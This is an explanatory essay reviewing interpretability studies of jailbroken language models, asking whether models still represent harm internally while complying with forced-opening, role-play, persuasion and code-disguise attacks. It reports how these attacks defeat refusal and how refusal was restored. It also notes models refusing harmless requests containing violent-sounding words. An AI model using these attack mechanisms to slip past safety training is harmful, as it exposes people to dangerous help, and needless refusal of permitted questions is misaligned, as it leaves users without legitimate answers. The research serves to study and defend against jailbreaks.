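# Does a jailbroken model act against its own values? Three readings of harm recognition without refusal

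## Harm recognition without refusal, and three ways to read it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to decline requests for help with serious harm. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply anyway.

When researchers look inside a model during a successful jailbreak, they often find that its internal activity still separates the harmful request from harmless ones, about as sharply as when the model refuses. *Harm recognition*, an internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, usually occurs with *refusal*, the behaviour of declining to do what someone asks, but in these cases it occurs without refusal.

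Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured both harm recognition and refusal in a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused all 100 harmful requests when Kwon put them plainly. It refused only 3 when Kwon used a *forced opening*, a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Of the answers that were not refusals, 94% contained coherent harmful content. A simple classifier scored the model's internal state at the end of each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The requests that the model fulfilled with a forced opening scored 0.975, the plain harmful requests it refused scored 0.966, and harmless requests scored 0.055. Kwon found much the same in three other small models and in one with 14 billion parameters.

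There are at least three ways to interpret a model that recognizes harm but doesn't refuse. One natural interpretation is that it acts against its own values, or that it knows better. Choosing between the interpretations depends on exactly what the researchers measured.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers that revise it. The list as it stands after a given layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the revision as a sum:

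$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

Here *t* is the token's position and *l* is the layer. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. The other term, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Each layer adds to the token's existing hidden state, which never depends on later tokens.

Software also wraps a chat model's conversation in a template, which adds markers for where the user's turn ends and where the answer starts. The model processes the request and then the markers before it generates its answer one token at a time, with each token added to the input for the next. The end of the request and the start of the answer are therefore a few tokens apart, and researchers can read hidden states at either position.

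This one-way flow makes Kwon's result somewhat less surprising. The forced opening comes after the request, so it cannot alter the hidden states that the model has already computed for the request. As Kwon points out, the harm reading is identical with and without the attack by construction. The result is still informative because it shows that the model builds a full-strength harm reading and then complies.

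### What safety training adds

Developers train a chat model in stages. They start with a *base model*, which learns only to predict text from a very large collection of it. They then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a character, the Assistant, that the model presents by default. *Safety training* is the later training that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests.

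Refusal comes mostly from this later stage, though base models already refuse some requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, by counting answers that began with stock refusal phrases. The base version refused 21% of harmful requests and the chat version 98%. On a different set of requests, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) found refusal rates between 16% and 48% in three base models. It also cites earlier evidence that the hidden states of base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, a model may learn the distinction from ordinary text before anyone trains the model to act on it, and anyone who speaks of the model's "own" values has to say which stage of training supplied them.

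### Probes, directions and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a feature in a model's hidden states. Kwon's probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

A *direction* is a line in the space of hidden states along which one feature varies. The standard way to find one needs no training at all. Researchers pick a layer and a token position, average the hidden states over a set of harmful requests, average them over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

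$$d = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

*H* is the harmful set, *B* the harmless (benign) set, and *h(x)* the hidden state for request *x*. This is the *difference in means*.

Real hidden states have a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests have hidden states (5, 6) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless requests have hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean scores 1.4, so the halfway point is 3.9. A new request with hidden state (4, 3) scores 4.8, which puts it on the harmful side.

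*Steering* means adding a direction to hidden states, or removing it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless state (2, 0) gives (5, 4) and raises its score from 1.2 to 6.2. Removing the direction from (4, 3) means subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.12, −0.84), with a score of zero. The rest of the computation then runs as usual on the changed state, and the model writes its response.

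Probes and steering support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a standard review of the method, called what follows from a good score "less obvious". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, also write that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. Steering gives better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers change something in the model and observe the result. But it can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the feature, so the strength of the evidence depends on the experiment's controls.

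The best-known result from these methods comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper left open whether the direction represented refusal, harm, danger or nothing that has a simple name. Zhao and colleagues cite five papers that assumed it represented harmfulness as well as refusal, which was easy to assume because the direction was found by the subtraction above, harmful minus harmless.

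If the assumption held, anything that suppressed refusal would also suppress harm recognition, so it would be hard to explain how a model could recognize harm without refusing. But the assumption has not held up well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two later findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate harmfulness direction by reading the model's activations at the end of the request instead of at the start of the answer.

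### How widely the pattern holds

Role-play jailbreaks are a harder test than a forced opening, which leaves the request untouched. They surround the request with a persona and a scenario, which could change how the model represents it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and computed the difference between their mean representations, with and without role-play. They then scored how strong the difference under role-play was along the original direction, where 1 means as strong as without role-play. For requests that the model refused when plain but not under role-play, the score in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model kept refusing despite the role-play, the score where the answer begins was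 0.26 to 0.30, which is higher but still far below 1.

Other jailbreaks do not fit this pattern. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona left the harmfulness direction active and suppressed the refusal direction. Rewriting the request in other terms suppressed the harmfulness direction and left the refusal direction active, yet the jailbreak still succeeded. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. So in two of the three cases, the model's hidden states did not mark the request as harmful while the model was reading it. The harm signal appeared later, as the model wrote its answer, strongly for the rewritten requests and more weakly for the disguised ones.

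*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also reports this pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of an answer together instead of writing from left to right. A classifier applied to hidden states in the answer gave a median score of 0.998 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. A signal that only tracked refusal would have produced the reverse. But the top tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the classifier was probably picking up some refusal as well.

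### Three readings

The researchers' wording favours one interpretation or another. Zhao and colleagues write of a model's "internal belief" that a request is harmful. Chua and colleagues write that the model "knows what it is producing". Kwon writes that the forced opening leaves the refusal mechanism "overpowered", then adds that the word is only descriptive. The experiments don't depend on these words, but the words imply claims about what sort of thing a model is. Three such claims are worth stating separately.

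On the *override reading*, the model has an *evaluative self*, a stable and connected set of values from which it judges what it should do. The persisting harm signal is part of that judgment, and the jailbreak overrides the judgment. The human parallels are coercion and weakness of will, in which a person acts against their own *better judgment*, meaning their judgment of which of their options is best, all things considered.

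On the *dissociation reading*, the harm signal is stored knowledge, not anyone's judgment. Safety training connected a harm classifier to refusal, and the jailbreak breaks that connection while the classifier keeps working. The model is roughly like a smoke detector that still senses smoke after someone has cut the wire to its siren, and few people would say the detector is acting against its values.

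On the *no-unified-self reading*, one process in the network marks the request as harmful, another produces the answer, and the two don't belong to a single agent. A jailbroken model therefore can't act against its own judgment, because that would require the same agent to judge and to act.

Three questions sort these readings.

| | Does the model have a stable set of values? | Does the persisting signal express them? | Does the signal take part in action? |
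|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Yes | Yes | Yes: it pulls towards refusal and loses |
| Dissociation | Either answer will do | No | No, not while the jailbreak works |
| No unified self | No | No: there are none to express | Either answer will do |

The override reading is incompatible with both of the others. It differs from the no-unified-self reading on whether the model has stable values, and from the dissociation reading on what the harm-recognition signal is and whether it has any effect.

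The dissociation and no-unified-self readings can both be true, if the model has no unified self and its harm classifier has no effect on the answer. Each can also be true alone. If a model has stable values that show up elsewhere in its behaviour, but this particular signal is only a classifier, then dissociation holds and the no-unified-self reading fails. The reverse is true if the harm signal pushes towards refusal, a stronger tendency pushes towards continuing the text, and neither counts as the verdict of the model as a whole. An experimenter would then see just what the override reading predicts. Evidence that the harm signal still influences the answer therefore counts against dissociation, but it doesn't favour an overridden self over no unified self.

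The table leaves out two combinations of answers. First, a model might have stable values and a harm signal that pushes towards refusal without expressing those values, much as a drilled habit can move a person who also has values. None of the three readings describes that model. Second, the signal might express the model's stable values but have no influence on its answer, which is roughly the position of a person whose arm someone else is moving by force. A defender of the override reading could adopt this second description, but would have to drop the comparison with weakness of will, where a person's better judgment normally still has some influence.

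The answers may also differ from one jailbreak to the next. The attack should not change whether a model has stable values, but it could easily change whether the harm signal takes part in action, so dissociation might be right about a full-strength forced opening and wrong about a weaker one. If a rewritten request never sets off the harm signal during reading, the jailbreak has no recognition to override or disconnect at that point, and the nearest human parallel is a person who has been deceived.

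## Whether the persisting signal is a judgment of harm

All three readings assume that the signal surviving a jailbreak is about harm, but researchers have only a score. A high score might mean that the model has judged the request to be harmful, but it might also mean that the request contains alarming words, that its phrasing resembles a well-known test set, or that the model is about to refuse.

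### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues did the most to separate harm from refusal. They studied Llama2-chat, Llama3-instruct and Qwen2-instruct, three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they deleted the markers between the request and the answer, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama3, from 100% to 85% in Llama2 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The models had read the whole request either way, so part of the refusal seemed to form only at the markers. This gave the researchers two places to look, the last token of the request and the last token before the answer.

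At both places they compared four groups of requests. Two of the groups are the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. These are needed to separate harm from refusal, because in the other two groups the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one. Many of the refused harmless requests contain violent words used innocently, such as "strangle" in a question about options trading. The answered harmful requests should sit near the refused harmful ones if hidden states group by harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they group by refusal.

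In all three models, the hidden states grouped mainly by harm at the end of the request and mainly by refusal just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a harmfulness score:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the request, *l* is the layer, *L* is the number of layers, and the two *μ* terms are the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. The *cosine* compares the directions of two vectors (lists of numbers), regardless of their magnitudes. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If a request's cosine at one layer is 0.7 with the harmful average and 0.4 with the harmless average, that layer contributes 0.3. The score is the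 mean contribution across layers, and a positive score puts the request on the harmful side. The same formula, applied just before the answer with averages for refused and accepted requests, gives a refusal score.

In Llama2, many of the harmful requests that the model answered had positive harmfulness scores, and the harmless requests that it refused had negative ones. The second result makes it harder to treat the score as the model's considered judgment. If a jailbroken model acts against its own judgment when it answers a request it scores as harmful, then a model that refuses to explain options trading also acts against its own judgment that the question is harmless. That description is possible, but it seems at least as natural to say that the model has an overcautious habit.

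Steering gave the first causal evidence. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, a difference in means at the end of the request, to the hidden states of harmless requests. At the best layer, Llama3 then refused 94% of them. Adding the refusal direction, which they computed at the position just before the answer, produced 100% refusal. The harmfulness direction had much less effect in Qwen2 and Llama2, and they suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to cause refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result in a multilingual model, where the effect of adding a harm direction once, at layer 10, disappeared before the output.

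This evidence leaves an obvious alternative. Since both directions cause refusal, the "harmfulness" direction might just be a weaker refusal direction.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two possibilities predict opposite answers. They appended a question to the request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, an undisturbed model should answer "No", a word typical of refusal. The correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly", which is typical of compliance.

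If the harmfulness direction only pushes the model towards refusing, adding it should keep the model's answer at "No". If it represents harm, adding it should make the model treat the question about the lights as harmful and change its answer to "Certainly".

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". In the reverse test, which used harmful requests for which the correct answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results for Llama3 were consistent with these.

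Like other steering results, this is causal evidence, but it is also evidence about harm in particular. Steering along the same harmfulness direction makes a model decline an ordinary harmless request and reply "Certainly" in the inverted task. A direction that only pushed the model towards declining, or only towards agreeing, could not do both. The simplest explanation is that the direction changes how harmful the request appears to the model, which then works out the reply the task calls for.

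There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The first is that the interventions differed in more than direction. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. At the same tokens, then, the harmfulness direction flips answers while the refusal direction does very little. This is still a difference, but a less striking one than if the two had opposite effects.

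Replication has also been mixed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran the same kind of test on newer models. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. It initially appeared to flip 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in a rerun that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, it flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore reasonably good for the Qwen models and weaker for Llama.

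Finally, "harmfulness" may be several things. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of risk in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. On requests from that category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed every answer to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of answers to "No", and subtracting an average over all categories changed 52%. A single harmfulness score therefore combines several more specific ones. Zhao and colleagues call their paper an "existence proof", which seems right because it shows that some models represent harm separately from refusal, but not how they do it or whether larger models do the same.

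### Jailbreaks that change the reading

If the score tracks how the model interprets a request, an attacker should be able to lower it by presenting the request differently. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request with reasons for granting it, can lower the score. They compared persuasion with adding a string of text that a search procedure has found to work and with placing the request in a ready-made scenario. They classified each successful jailbreak by whether its harmfulness score was above or below zero.

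| Share still scored as harmful | Llama2 | Llama3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Ready-made scenario | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| No jailbreak, but the model complied | 94% | 59% | 55% |

In Llama2, more than half of the successful persuasion attacks scored as harmless. The last row covers plainly worded harmful requests that the models answered. In Qwen2, 45% of those scored as harmless, so much ordinary compliance may involve no conflict. Some of these will be classifier errors, since a score below zero doesn't prove that the model took the request to be harmless.

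Chua and colleagues found that three families of attack moved the two signals in three different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting attack pushed the harm signal below its level for ordinary harmless requests in nearly every layer. They suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions, so the model represents them as the opposite of harmful.

The three attacks differed less clearly in Qwen2.5-7B. The persona and rewriting attacks both produced moderate to high readings on both directions, and only the code disguise produced readings like those of a harmless request. The same type of attack can therefore suppress the harm signal in one model but not in another.

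Chua and colleagues used a different method to measure the harm signal that returns during the answer. They removed the refusal direction to obtain harmful answers, averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of those answers, and subtracted the average for harmless answers. The resulting direction separates harmful text from harmless text. Its activation during a jailbreak reflects the kind of text the model has produced so far, which needn't involve a judgment about the request or about whether to continue. In Qwen2.5-7B the signal is also hard to distinguish from refusal, because the harm and refusal directions for answers had a cosine of 0.69 in a late layer.

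Models still seem to recognise harm during attacks that unfold over several turns. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harm directions kept separating requests more reliably than refusal-related directions did. For encoded requests, behaviour alone can't show whether recognition persists. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a low refusal rate is compatible with both an intact harm signal that goes unused and a damaged one. The paper tried to distinguish the two with a probe, but withdrew the attempt because the probe didn't meet the paper's own standards.

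### Harm or alarming words

A score can separate harmful from harmless requests without measuring harm. Harmful requests tend to contain words such as "bomb", and a probe trained on them might learn the words. Kwon tested this by sorting requests in two ways, by whether they were harmful and by whether they contained words from a list of alarming terms. Kwon fixed the list before looking at any results and used 120 requests in each group. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, without a jailbreak:

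| Requests | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 8% | 0.035 |

The alarming words did not affect the harm score or refusal among harmful requests, but among harmless ones they affected refusal a lot and the score a little. Kwon also fitted a logistic regression that predicted refusal from both factors, with a weight of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for wording. The 2.20 probably overstates the effect of wording, since the two harmless groups came from different collections and differ in more than vocabulary.

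Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, so the test could not have shown a small effect of wording on those requests. Kwon therefore repeated it on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. Wording has some influence on refusal, but whether the request is harmful has far more.

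This is good evidence that the probe detects more than alarming words, but weaker evidence that it detects more than a style. Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions that Kwon had also used to train the probe. The average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest, a collection with different phrasing. Harmless XSTest questions that merely sound harmful averaged 0.21, and 12% of them scored above the 0.5 threshold. So the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in unfamiliar phrasing, but it misses many harmful requests. Adding a second source of harmful requests to the training data raised the average for harmful XSTest requests from 0.49 to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarm rate on the harmless questions from 12% to 64%.

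Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, make the strongest case that probes learn style. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in the training data, but accuracy often dropped sharply on new collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29% on one set of harmful requests and 42% on another. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled most of these new questions as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same questions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

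They also report false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, far more than Kwon's 12%. The two studies used different models, training sets and layers, and any of these could explain the gap. Whether a probe shows that the model recognizes harm therefore depends heavily on which probe is used.

Another problem is that Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness from the hidden state at the last token of a request, and that state partly reflects which token it is, such as a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the last token explained the requests' scores along the harm direction in 71 of 75 runs. When the study compared only requests that ended in the same token, models with the same training recipe still gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.74. Something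 other than the last token was therefore affecting the scores, though this check alone can't show that it was harm.

A probe that fails on new phrasing has learned the wrong thing, but the model may still represent harm in a way that a better probe would find. The failure also matters less for comparisons within one collection. Kwon compared refused and answered requests that both came from AdvBench, so a bias towards AdvBench phrasing should raise both scores about equally. The comparison therefore still supports the claim that the signal survives the jailbreak, but it doesn't show what the signal represents. The inversion task is better evidence of that than any probe score, because the model's own answer about harm changes when researchers change the signal.

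### What a low cosine shows

Papers in this area often cite a cosine near zero between the harm and refusal directions as evidence that the two are separate. Zhao and colleagues report about 0.1 in Llama2. Kwon drew a strong conclusion from a similar figure but later withdrew it.

When Kwon balanced harm against alarming wording, the refusal direction was closer to harm (a cosine of 0.34 in the middle layers) than to wording (0.13). An earlier version of the analysis computed the harm and refusal directions from XSTest and found a cosine of about 0.1 between them in the deep layers, which seemed to show that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. But the model refuses many of XSTest's harmless questions because they sound alarming. Those questions went into the average for refused requests, so the refusal direction partly captured alarming wording, which lowered its cosine with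 harm.

A direction computed from averages depends on what goes into the averages. Zhao and colleagues avoid Kwon's mistake because they built both directions from largely the same kinds of request. But they read the directions at different tokens, which can also lower the cosine between them. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states just before the answer vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, far fewer than at the tokens of the request. Information about content and information about the decision are therefore likely to look unrelated whether or not one drives the other. The cosine also varies with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers.

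Kwon also looked for a direction that tracks only the decision whether to refuse, by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered under a weak forced opening. The cosine between this direction and the harm direction was only 0.06. Yet the two were about equally accurate at picking out the refused request from a pair of one refused and one answered, at 65% for the new direction and 64% for the harm direction. A probe using the whole hidden state reached about 85%. The decision seems to be spread over many directions in this model, so the angle between any two of them is weak evidence about how the decision is represented.

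A low cosine between the harm and refusal directions can't show that harm and refusal are causally separate, because later layers can compute refusal from harm even if the two directions are at right angles. So the low cosines don't support the dissociation reading by themselves. Kwon's corrected result, that refusal mostly follows harm, counts against any version of that reading in which harm and refusal are unconnected in normal operation.

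### From "this is harmful" to "I should not do this"

Even if the signal does represent harm, that may not be enough to support the override reading. A toxicologist who recognizes that a dose is lethal could use that knowledge to treat a patient or to poison one. The override reading requires that the model act against its better judgment, meaning its judgment about what to do after weighing the harm against everything else relevant to the choice.

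The experiments mostly concern judgments about harmful effects, like those a toxicologist makes. Zhao and colleagues asked their models whether a prompt could cause harm, and in other versions whether it encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards. They came closest to a practical question with Llama3, which they asked whether complying would be harmful. Even there, the answer "Certainly" describes a consequence of complying, and leaves open whether the model should comply anyway and whether it has any view on that.

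Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment bears on this gap because it compares refusal with moral judgment within one model, the open 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The experiment used matched pairs of requests that lead the model to opposite moral verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the hidden state from one request in a pair to the other, then measured how much of the difference in refusal, and how much of the difference in moral judgment, transferred. The copied part contained moral information, and its size increased from 1 dimension to 3, 8 and then 16.

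As the slices widened, the share of the moral-judgment difference that carried over rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. For refusal, the share rose from 0.03 to 0.27 and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.24, below the 0.33 that came from copying the harm direction alone. Refusal in OLMo-3 appears to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal and to make little use of the wider moral information behind the model's moral verdicts. If so, a jailbreak that defeats refusal could leave the model's moral judgment untouched because refusal does not depend on it.

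The result rests on 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for the overall difference between refusal and judgment includes zero. OLMo-3 also refuses only about 17% of the most severe requests in the test, which makes it an odd model for studying refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, similar shares of the refusal difference (0.85) and the moral-judgment difference (0.79) carried over, and the harm direction alone accounted for only 0.59 of refusal. Removing the refusal direction also cut the accuracy of Llama's moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, but barely changed the accuracy of OLMo-3's. An override reading is therefore easier to defend for Llama, where refusal and moral judgment seem to share much of their basis.

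Still, making a moral judgment about a scenario is different from deciding how to act oneself, and none of these experiments isolates a state in which the model has settled what it should do. In some models and under some jailbreaks, the experiments have found a representation that a request is harmful, and changing that representation can change what the model says and does. The override reading also requires the model to have concluded that, all things considered, it should not comply.

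## Where recognition stops shaping the answer

A model's harm signal normally helps cause its refusal of a plainly worded harmful request, so a jailbreak that leaves the signal intact must interfere somewhere between the signal and the answer. Researchers have looked for that point most closely in two kinds of attack, forced openings and role-play, and it seems to differ between them.

### When the attacker begins the answer

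*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offered an early explanation of why forced openings work. It argued that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer, where refusals begin, so an attacker who supplies a different opening bypasses most of what the training changed.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the position of a phrase alone affects compliance with harmful requests. The phrase sounded like the start of a helpful answer and appeared either inside the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. Llama-2-7B-chat complied with no harmful requests when the phrase was in the user's message, but with 16%, 26% and 58% of requests in three standard collections when it was at the start of the answer. The requests and the phrase were the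 same in both conditions, so the difference came from whose turn the phrase appeared in.

Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused only 3% of harmful requests when its answers began with a forced opening. Larger models resisted somewhat better, with Qwen2.5-7B refusing 24% and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refusing 15%. The attack also worked when the harm lay in the user's apparent purpose rather than the wording. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15 of 24 ambiguous requests without a forced opening, and none of those 15 with one.

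The forced words come too late to change the harm reading at the request or the hidden states at the markers that follow it. At the last marker, a model under attack has exactly the hidden states from which it would refuse if it wrote the first word itself. The forced opening therefore replaces the start of the refusal but doesn't prevent the model from getting ready to refuse. The remaining question is why the model continues from the forced words.

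### Bringing the refusal back

Kwon tried to restore refusal by editing the model's computation while it answered. The edit with the largest effect was the least informative. Replacing the hidden state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful requests brought refusal back to about 100%, but so did using an average state from harmless requests, so information about harm can't explain the effect. Any large disturbance at this point seems to disrupt the continuation and make the model fall back on refusing.

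The more informative repairs therefore needed controls that disturbed the model equally without carrying the relevant information.

| Edit during a forced-opening attack | Refusal after the edit | Refusal after the control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction | 48% | 14% |
| Add the model's own refusing state | 74% | 0% |
| Cut attention to the forced words | 24% | 1% |

For the top row, Kwon added the harm direction to the hidden states of the answer, including those of the forced words. The control added random directions of the same size, at right angles to the harm direction. Individual random directions restored refusal anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time, so disturbing the hidden states accounts for part of the 48%, but the harm direction restored refusal much more often than a typical random one. When Kwon computed the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another,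 the figures were 42% and 13%. Most of the additional answers that didn't count as refusals were harmless evasions, so the refusal rate probably understates the edit's effect.

The "refusing state" in the next row is the difference Kwon computed between two averages of the model's hidden states early in the answer, one from when it refused plain requests and one from when it complied under attack. Adding this difference restored refusal to 74% on new requests, while a random addition of the same size restored none. In Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, the figures were 69% and 2%. Adding the difference raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

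This is the most effective repair, but it restores more than harm recognition, because the difference between writing a refusal and writing a compliant answer includes everything that goes with being partway through a refusal. The result shows that the model can still refuse after a forced opening, but not that a stronger harm signal alone would make it refuse.

In the last row, Kwon blocked the model's attention to the forced words. At each step, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, and the forced words received about 8% of it. Kwon set their share to zero for the first few generated tokens and increased the other shares to compensate. The control removed an equal share from tokens in the request. Blocking attention to the forced words raised refusal from 3% to 24% and reduced answers with harmful procedural content from 51% to 18%. With the control, 50% of answers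 still had such content. The edit can't affect the first word the model generates, so it tests why the model keeps complying, not why it starts.

All three edits worked early in the answer. Adding the harm direction over the forced words and the first half of an 18-token answer restored about as much refusal (42%) as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The edit also had to include the forced words. When Kwon changed only the tokens that the model had generated, refusal stayed at 3% or less. Refusal returned to 86% after a very short opening but to at most 12% after a long one.

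*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer made models start refusing again, however far into the answer it was inserted. This is compatible with Kwon's weak results in the second half, because the marker gives the model a new start of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. Some of the benefit could come from disturbing the continuation, as in Kwon's failed control. But hidden states at the inserted marker also separated harmful answers from harmless ones much better than those at the last generated token, so the marker seems to make the harm information easier to use as well.

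### Overpowered or passively continued

There are two ways to describe what happens after the forced words. Refusal may be *overpowered*, meaning that the harm signal still pushes the model towards refusing as it writes, but a stronger push towards continuing outweighs it. Or the answer may be *passively continued*, meaning that the model extends the text, as any language model does, and little or nothing pushes it towards refusing.

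Kwon's best evidence on this comes from the base model of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no safety training. Cutting attention to the forced opening lowered the share of its answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the share stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, against 66% in the control. If the forced opening worked by switching off a refusal mechanism that safety training had installed, cutting attention to it should have mattered much less in models without that mechanism.

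So the forced words have a similar effect on a model that never learned to be an assistant. The simplest explanation is ordinary text continuation, in which the opening makes a certain kind of text likely and the model keeps drawing on it as it writes. Safety training then affects what happens when the opening's influence weakens. The chat model goes back to refusing, while the base model's answer becomes less effective as harmful instructions.

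This control counts against a special mechanism by which the opening suppresses the harm signal, because the base model depends on the opening too. But a general tendency to continue from the opening could still outweigh a learned tendency to refuse, and testing the base model can't show whether the chat model has a tendency to refuse that works against the opening.

Kwon therefore measured where probability went when attention to the opening was cut. A model gives every possible next token a probability, so probability that leaves the compliant continuation has to go to other tokens. The measure was the fraction of it that went to tokens that begin a refusal:

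$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\,\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}$$

The chat model's concentration was 0.24 and the base model's was 0.03, so safety training has evidently added something that draws the answer towards refusal. The effect here was small, because the compliant continuation lost only 5.6 percentage points of probability in the chat model and about a quarter of that went to refusal. Kwon points out that the measure can't distinguish between a suppressed tendency re-emerging and a default taking over when nothing else is likely.

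Results from the larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, favour the second possibility. Cutting attention to the opening eliminated harmful procedural content, compared with 23% in the control. But the refusal rate didn't rise; it was 24% before the cut and 20% after. If the opening had been suppressing a strong tendency to refuse, the cut should have increased refusals.

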